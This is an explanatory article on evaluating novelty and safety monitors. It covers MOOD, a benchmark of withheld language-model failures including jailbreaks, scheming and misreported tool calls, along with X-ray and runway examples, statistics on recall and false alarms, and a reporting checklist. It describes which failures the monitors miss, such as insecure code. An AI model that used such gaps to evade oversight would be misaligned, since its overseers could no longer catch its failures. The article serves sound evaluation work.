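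Commercial safety classifiers train on many more kinds of failure than MOOD's training set contains, and this variety might help them recognise new ones. To test this, Feng and colleagues moved some of the withheld failures into the training set. For example, after training on undisclosed tool calls, the Gemma 2 9B classifier detected 28.4% of misreported tool calls, up from 0.6%. But both failures involve tools, so the improvement may come from their similarity rather than from more varied training data.

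Feng and colleagues separated the two explanations by comparing two ways of using the other six failures. In the first, called the union, they trained six classifiers, each with one additional failure, and counted a test conversation as detected if any of the six flagged it. In the second, they trained one classifier on all six additional failures. Both can benefit from a similar failure in the training data, but only the single classifier learns from the six together.

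| Failure kept out of training | Union of six classifiers | One classifier trained on all six |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Misreported tool calls | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Undisclosed tool calls | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme flattery | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling the user | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Training on all six together clearly helped with scheming and undisclosed tool calls, but did little for most of the others. Results for scheming improved in all six models, while those for undisclosed tool calls improved only in the Gemma family and in the smallest Qwen model, where recall was still under 2%. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied training data alone.

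The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single classifier. Each of the six classifiers in the union may flag a different 1% of safe conversations, so the union's false positive rate could be as high as 6%. The benefit of variety may therefore be smaller than the table suggests. Even so, the single classifier missed 98% of the insecure code.

### What pre-training may already have covered

The main objection to MOOD is that it withheld failures only from the last stage of training. The models' pre-training text probably included discussions of jailbreaks, flattery and insecure code. A future failure that nobody has written about could be harder to detect.

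Feng and colleagues accept that the pre-trained models may have already seen the failures, but argue that models learn which behaviour counts as safe mostly in later training. Leaving failures out of that stage therefore closely imitates what happens when a commercial system meets an unforeseen failure. They add that if pre-training had taught the safety classifiers to recognise these failures, the classifiers would not have missed so many.

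This is a good answer for the safety classifier, which has to judge whether a conversation is harmful, but it is less complete for the novelty scores, which only have to detect that a conversation is unusual. As with pre-training on X-rays that show pacemakers, pre-training on similar text may have produced features that help the Mahalanobis distance here but would not help with a truly new failure. MOOD would then overestimate recall. For perplexity, MOOD could instead underestimate recall, since text that resembles the pre-training data has lower perplexity.

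Among the six versions of the Mahalanobis score, those using the pre-trained model's own representations raised average recall by only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points over the classifier alone. Those using representations that had been through safety training raised it more. This is some evidence for the reply, because the pre-trained representations should have worked well if pre-training had supplied the useful features.

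Results with images suggest that the objection can matter. Techapanurak and Okatani withheld five dog breeds from a network's training and allowed some overlap with the breeds in ImageNet. Starting from ImageNet pre-training instead of random weights raised the AUROC of the largest softmax probability from 0.611 to 0.887. In their food experiment, they removed the classes that also appear in ImageNet, and pre-training raised the AUROC only from 0.825 to 0.846. The dog networks had more room to improve, so overlap may explain only part of the difference.

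The more thorough solution is to withhold the feature from pre-training as well, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with renditions. They had to train each CLIP model from scratch, which took several days for the larger datasets. For a large language model, this would mean finding every relevant passage in the pre-training text and repeating the most expensive stage of training. A hospital with a small X-ray network could do it much more easily. It could remove pacemakers from its scans, then train one network on them from random weights and another from a pre-trained starting point. If only the pre-trained network's detector flags pacemakers, the hospital should check whether the pre-training images included them before expecting the same success with a new device.

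## Measuring detectors and interpreting the results

A detector's recall depends on what the hospital wants it to catch. The target could be every scan with a new feature, every scan the classifier misdiagnoses, or every scan whose misdiagnosis would harm a patient.

### What counts as a correct alarm

Suppose the second hospital tests two detectors on 1,000 scans, and each flags 100 of them. One detector measures distance from the training data, and the other measures the classifier's confidence.

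| Scans | Number | Flagged by distance | Flagged by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, correct diagnosis | 880 | 9 | 66 |
| Familiar, wrong diagnosis | 20 | 1 | 14 |
| Pacemaker, correct diagnosis | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Pacemaker, wrong diagnosis | 20 | 18 | 12 |

The distance detector flags 90 of the 100 pacemaker scans, and the confidence detector flags 20. The confidence detector catches more of the wrong diagnoses, 26 of 40 compared with 19 of 40. The distance detector could do better if the hospital counted only the wrong diagnoses that would harm patients. If 10 of the wrong diagnoses would send a sick patient home, and 7 of those patients have pacemakers, the distance detector might catch 7 of the 10 and the confidence detector 4.

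Guérin and colleagues object to using novelty as a stand-in for error. They would judge a monitor, meaning a detector that rejects unsafe predictions while a model is in use, by the wrong predictions it catches. They add that novelty is harder to define than error, because anyone with the correct label can check a prediction, but somebody has to decide how much brightening makes a photograph out-of-distribution.

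They tested the stand-in under ideal conditions by simulating a perfect detector, one that flags every new image and no familiar one. They used two networks and 27 sets of new images, including new classes, altured images and adversarial attacks, which are images changed deliberately to fool a model. A network is always wrong on new classes, but even with these sets the perfect detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most cases, because the network also misclassified some familiar images. It missed a larger share when the new images were altered or adversarial.

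These shares depend on how many images in the test contain new features, which may be rare in deployment. Suppose 100 of 100,000 scans show a pacemaker, and the classifier errs on 20% of those and 2% of the rest. It then makes 20 errors on pacemaker scans and 1,998 on the others, so a perfect pacemaker detector would catch about 1% of the errors.

The target also affected comparisons among six real detectors. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the training representations and flags anything outside them. It had the highest recall for errors but not for new images. When Guérin and colleagues drew the boxes using only training images that the network had classified correctly, average recall for errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, and precision, the share of alarms that are right, stayed at 0.68.

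Flagging a scan can still be useful before anyone knows whether its diagnosis is wrong. In the earlier logistic regression, random starting weights alone could give two developers opposite diagnoses for the same pacemaker patient. If detectors are scored on catching errors, flagging that scan counts as correct for the developer whose model was wrong and as a false alarm for the other, although neither model had learned anything about pacemakers. Flagging unfamiliar scans can also prompt a developer to collect pacemaker scans, even if the first few diagnoses happen to be right.

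*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which Guérin co-wrote, allows for both targets. It tests two monitors on a model that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. One monitor uses only the picture and flags unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges. The other flags internal activations of the model that are unlike those behind correct detections. The table gives shares of all images in each test.

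| Images | Monitor uses | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct detections rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The picture | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Ordinary | Activations | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| Mild noise | The picture | 31.9% | 0.0% | 67.9% |
| Mild noise | Activations | 3.9% | 28.0% | 11.4% |

On ordinary images, the two monitors caught about equally many errors, but the activation monitor rejected fewer than half as many correct detections. With mild noise, the picture monitor caught every error, while the activation monitor missed most of them. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other. They accept rejecting so many noisy images because such corruption is rare, but they consider the overall false alarm rate too high for safety-critical use.

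The picture monitor's perfect result with noise is less impressive given that it rejected 99.8% of the noisy images. It also barely distinguished good detections from bad ones on ordinary images, where 21% of the images it flagged contained an error, compared with 20% of all images. It did recognise noise, a condition in which the model generally does worse. The activation monitor picked out errors better on ordinary images, where 38% of its alarms were right. With mild noise, only 25% of its alarms were right, which is worse than flagging images at random, because 32% of all the noisy images contained an error.

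A novelty alarm is therefore a reason to stop relying on the classifier for a kind of scan until someone has tested it on those scans, while an error alarm is a reason to check one diagnosis.

### Recall at a usable false positive rate

AUROC equals a detector's recall averaged over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to it. If a hospital can't tolerate a false positive rate above 1%, nearly all of the AUROC comes from thresholds the hospital would never use.

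Two hypothetical detectors show how much this can matter. Detector A gives 30% of new inputs a higher score than any familiar input and scores the other 70% exactly like familiar ones. Detector B has Gaussian scores and raises the score of every new input by 1.5 standard deviations.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Recall at 20% false positives | 44% | 74% |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 31% | 20% |
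| Recall at 0.1% false positives | 30% | 6% |

A hospital that chose by AUROC would pick detector B, which finds a third fewer of the new inputs than detector A at a 1% false positive rate.

### How many alarms are right

Even a 1% false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. If a share $\pi$ of inputs have the new feature, and the detector has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, its precision is

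$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

On MOOD, the benchmark of withheld language-model failures, the best monitor had an average recall of about 45% at a 1% false positive rate. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 inputs at those rates.

| Inputs with the new feature | Right alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 22,500 | 500 | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 4,500 | 900 | 83% |
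| 1 in 100 | 450 | 990 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 45 | 999 | 4.3% |

The first row is a balanced test set. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) balanced their test set so they could average accuracy over many experiments, and left users to adjust for how often out-of-distribution inputs occur in practice. Without that adjustment, a hospital might expect 98% of alarms to be correct when 96% are false.

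A detector with a precision of 4.3% can still be useful. Reviewers would examine about 23 inputs for each new feature they found, which may be worthwhile if a review takes a minute and a miss could kill someone. For half the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.045%.

Harmless but novel inputs would add more false alarms. The MOOD monitor with both novelty scores flagged 97.8% of safe Swahili conversations. If 1% of the 100,000 inputs were conversations like these, they would add 978 false alarms and lower the precision in the last row to 2.2%.

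### How uncertain the threshold is

Feng and colleagues estimated the 1% false positive rate from about 22 false alarms among 2,160 familiar conversations. A count of that size has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{22}\approx4.7$, so another random sample could easily have had 13 or 31 conversations above the same threshold. The true rate is therefore roughly 0.6% to 1.4%. In the last row of the table, that range corresponds to 599 to 1,399 false alarms and a precision of 7.0% down to 3.1%.

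Measuring lower false-alarm rates takes much more data. At a rate of 0.045%, 2,160 familiar examples would produce about one false alarm. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, a developer would need about 6,700 familiar examples with no false alarms.

The calculation also assumes that familiar inputs seen during deployment resemble those in the sample. A new scanner could shift the scores of all the second hospital's scans, so the hospital may want to reset the threshold using its own scans. However, those scans can contain the features that the detector is supposed to find. If 5% of them showed pacemakers and got the highest scores, a threshold that flagged 1% of the scans would miss four out of five pacemaker scans.

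### The withheld feature as the unit of replication

A test on 1,000 pacemaker scans gives a precise estimate of a detector's recall for pacemakers, but it provides only one observation about new features in general, and adding more pacemaker scans would not change that.

Dario and colleagues dealt with a similar problem when they divided their training pictures. Pictures of the same runway are so alike that a random split would leak information between the training and validation sets, so they put all pictures of a given runway in the same set, with 22 runways for training and 5 for validation.

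Suppose a test has $K$ withheld features with $m$ inputs each. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of recall between features and $p$ is the average recall, the variance of the measured average is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{p(1-p)}{Km}.$$

Testing more inputs per feature shrinks only the second term. With both novelty scores, recall on MOOD's seven withheld failures ranged from 0.6% to 89.7%, with a standard deviation of 37.5 percentage points. If the seven were a random sample of possible failures, the 95% interval for average recall would run from about 5% to 74%. Treating all 10,235 conversations as independent would instead give an interval of 39% plus or minus one point.

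The same reasoning applies to comparisons between detectors. Adding both novelty scores to the safety classifier improved recall on six of the seven withheld failures. If the scores made no real difference, each failure would be equally likely to go up or down, and a split at least this uneven would occur with probability

$$2\times\frac{7+1}{2^7}=0.125.$$

This is the two-sided sign test, and its p-value is the same whether each set holds 100 conversations or 100,000. One of the six improvements amounted to about one more conversation out of 1,458. If that improvement had been a decline, the p-value would have been 0.45.

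The sign test ignores the size of the changes, and the largest gains were far bigger than the one loss. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks changes by size, gives a p-value of about 0.06. Adding only the Mahalanobis distance improved recall on all seven failures, for a sign-test p-value of 0.016. But Feng and colleagues compared the safety classifier with five variants, and multiplying the p-value by five to correct for this gives 0.08. The results suggest that the novelty scores improve recall, but seven failures are too few to be sure.

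The gains across six pre-trained models add little evidence, because all six were tested on the same seven failures. To get a p-value below 0.05 from the sign test, a developer needs at least six withheld features with improvement on all of them, or ten with improvement on nine.

Guérin and colleagues compared detectors across 54 scenarios instead of pooling images, and scenarios are closer to the right unit of analysis. But the scenarios overlap, since one kind of blur appears in six of them, once for each combination of three familiar datasets and two networks. Their statistical test assumes the scenarios are independent, so its p-values are probably too small.

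### Tuning on known outliers

Tuning a detector on withheld scans can inflate its result by chance alone. If 20 versions of a detector all have a true average recall of 40%, and each is measured with a random error of 5 percentage points, the best of the 20 will score about 49% on average, although it is no better than the rest.

Shafaei and colleagues measured how large the bias from familiar outliers can be. In the usual design, a developer fits a detector using one dataset of familiar images and one of outliers, then tests it on other images from the same two datasets. Their alternative, OD-test, uses three datasets:

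1. Train on familiar images.
2. Choose the threshold and other settings using held-back familiar images and one outlier dataset.
3. Test on new familiar images and a different outlier dataset.
4. Repeat with other combinations of datasets and average the results.

An ordinary classifier trained to tell familiar images from one set of outliers was almost perfect in the usual design. When the test outliers came from a third dataset, its accuracy averaged 68%, where guessing gives 50%. In general, the usual design overestimated accuracy most for methods with more freedom to fit the outliers. ODIN (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) did best on the more realistic images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%.

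Later work has used similar designs. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) sets aside one outlier dataset for tuning and averages results over the others. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) divides ImageNet classes into known classes, outlier classes available during training, and unknown classes that appear only in the test. Most methods worked well on new images from the outlier classes but tended to do poorly on the unknown classes.

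Even choosing a single threshold can introduce this bias. A high AUROC shows that a good threshold exists, but someone has to find it without seeing the new inputs. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how well 24 detectors caught wrong predictions under each of nine threats, including blur, new classes and adversarial attacks. They fitted thresholds on familiar images alone, or on familiar images plus examples of the tested threat, the other eight threats, or all nine.

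Thresholds fitted on familiar images and the tested threat worked best, so results from that design are too optimistic for an unforeseen threat. Adding the other eight threats was not a good substitute. Those threats varied so much that the scores of both correct and wrong predictions spread out, and the best threshold for the mixture suited none of them well. When the threat is unknown, Dang and colleagues recommend using familiar images alone, some of which the model misclassifies, and choosing the threshold that maximises

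$$\sqrt{\text{recall}\times(1-\text{false positive rate})}.$$

The more common F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was unreliable when the numbers of right and wrong predictions were very different. In 116 of 864 experiments, it led to a threshold that rejected every test input.

### What an artificial split supports

A hospital that withholds ten features and tunes nothing on them can draw conclusions about features that resemble those ten. To extend these conclusions to unforeseen features, it must assume that they are similar too. This assumption may be wrong because an experimenter can withhold only features that somebody has already noticed and labelled, and these may be easier to detect than the ones everybody missed. The withheld features could also be harder to detect, since designers sometimes include difficult cases on purpose. For example, Feng and colleagues chose insecure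 code because it differs so much from the failures in their training data.

If the $K$ withheld features and the next new feature were random draws from the same pool, each of the $K+1$ features would be equally likely to have the lowest recall. The next one would then be harder to detect than all the withheld ones with probability at most $1/(K+1)$, or 1 in 8 for seven withheld features. Experimenters can't sample from the features that will appear in the future, but choosing which known features to withhold at random still helps. The hospital could list 40 labelled devices, markings and scanner settings, then withhold 12 at random. The result would apply to the whole list, and nobody could bias it by picking the 12 easiest to detect.

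Tests by outsiders would support a broader claim. A separate group could choose the features, keep them secret, and test the detector once after the developer has fixed every setting. This would prevent the developer from tuning the detector to the test. The outsiders may also think of features that the developer would not, though they can still choose only features they know about.

Logged deployment cases are the most direct evidence because they contain features that nobody anticipated. The hospital would need to store every scan with its score and the version of the detector. If a radiologist later noticed an unfamiliar implant, staff could find earlier scans that show it and check the scores they received before anyone knew about it. Each discovery tests the detector on one new feature, so useful evidence could take years to accumulate. That evidence would also over-represent features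 that are conspicuous or harmful enough for somebody to notice.

Reviewers who check only the flagged scans cannot find what the detector missed. If 1 in 1,000 scans contains the new feature and the detector has 45% recall, it would miss 55 of the 100 such scans in a set of 100,000. Those 55 would be among 98,956 unflagged scans, so reviewers who sampled the unflagged scans at random would find about one for every 1,800 they checked.

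### A reporting checklist

Anyone who publishes a detector test should state:

- whether a correct alarm means a new feature, a wrong prediction or a harmful outcome
- how they defined and chose each withheld feature, and what else differed between the new and familiar inputs
- which decisions they made after seeing new inputs, and how many versions they tried
- recall at a false positive rate that users can afford, along with AUROC
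- the number of familiar examples behind the threshold, and an interval for the false positive rate
- results for each withheld feature, with any statistical test treating features as the sample
- the false positive rate on harmless novelties
- the expected number of right and false alarms at several plausible frequencies of the new feature
- the kinds of new feature to which they think the result applies, and why
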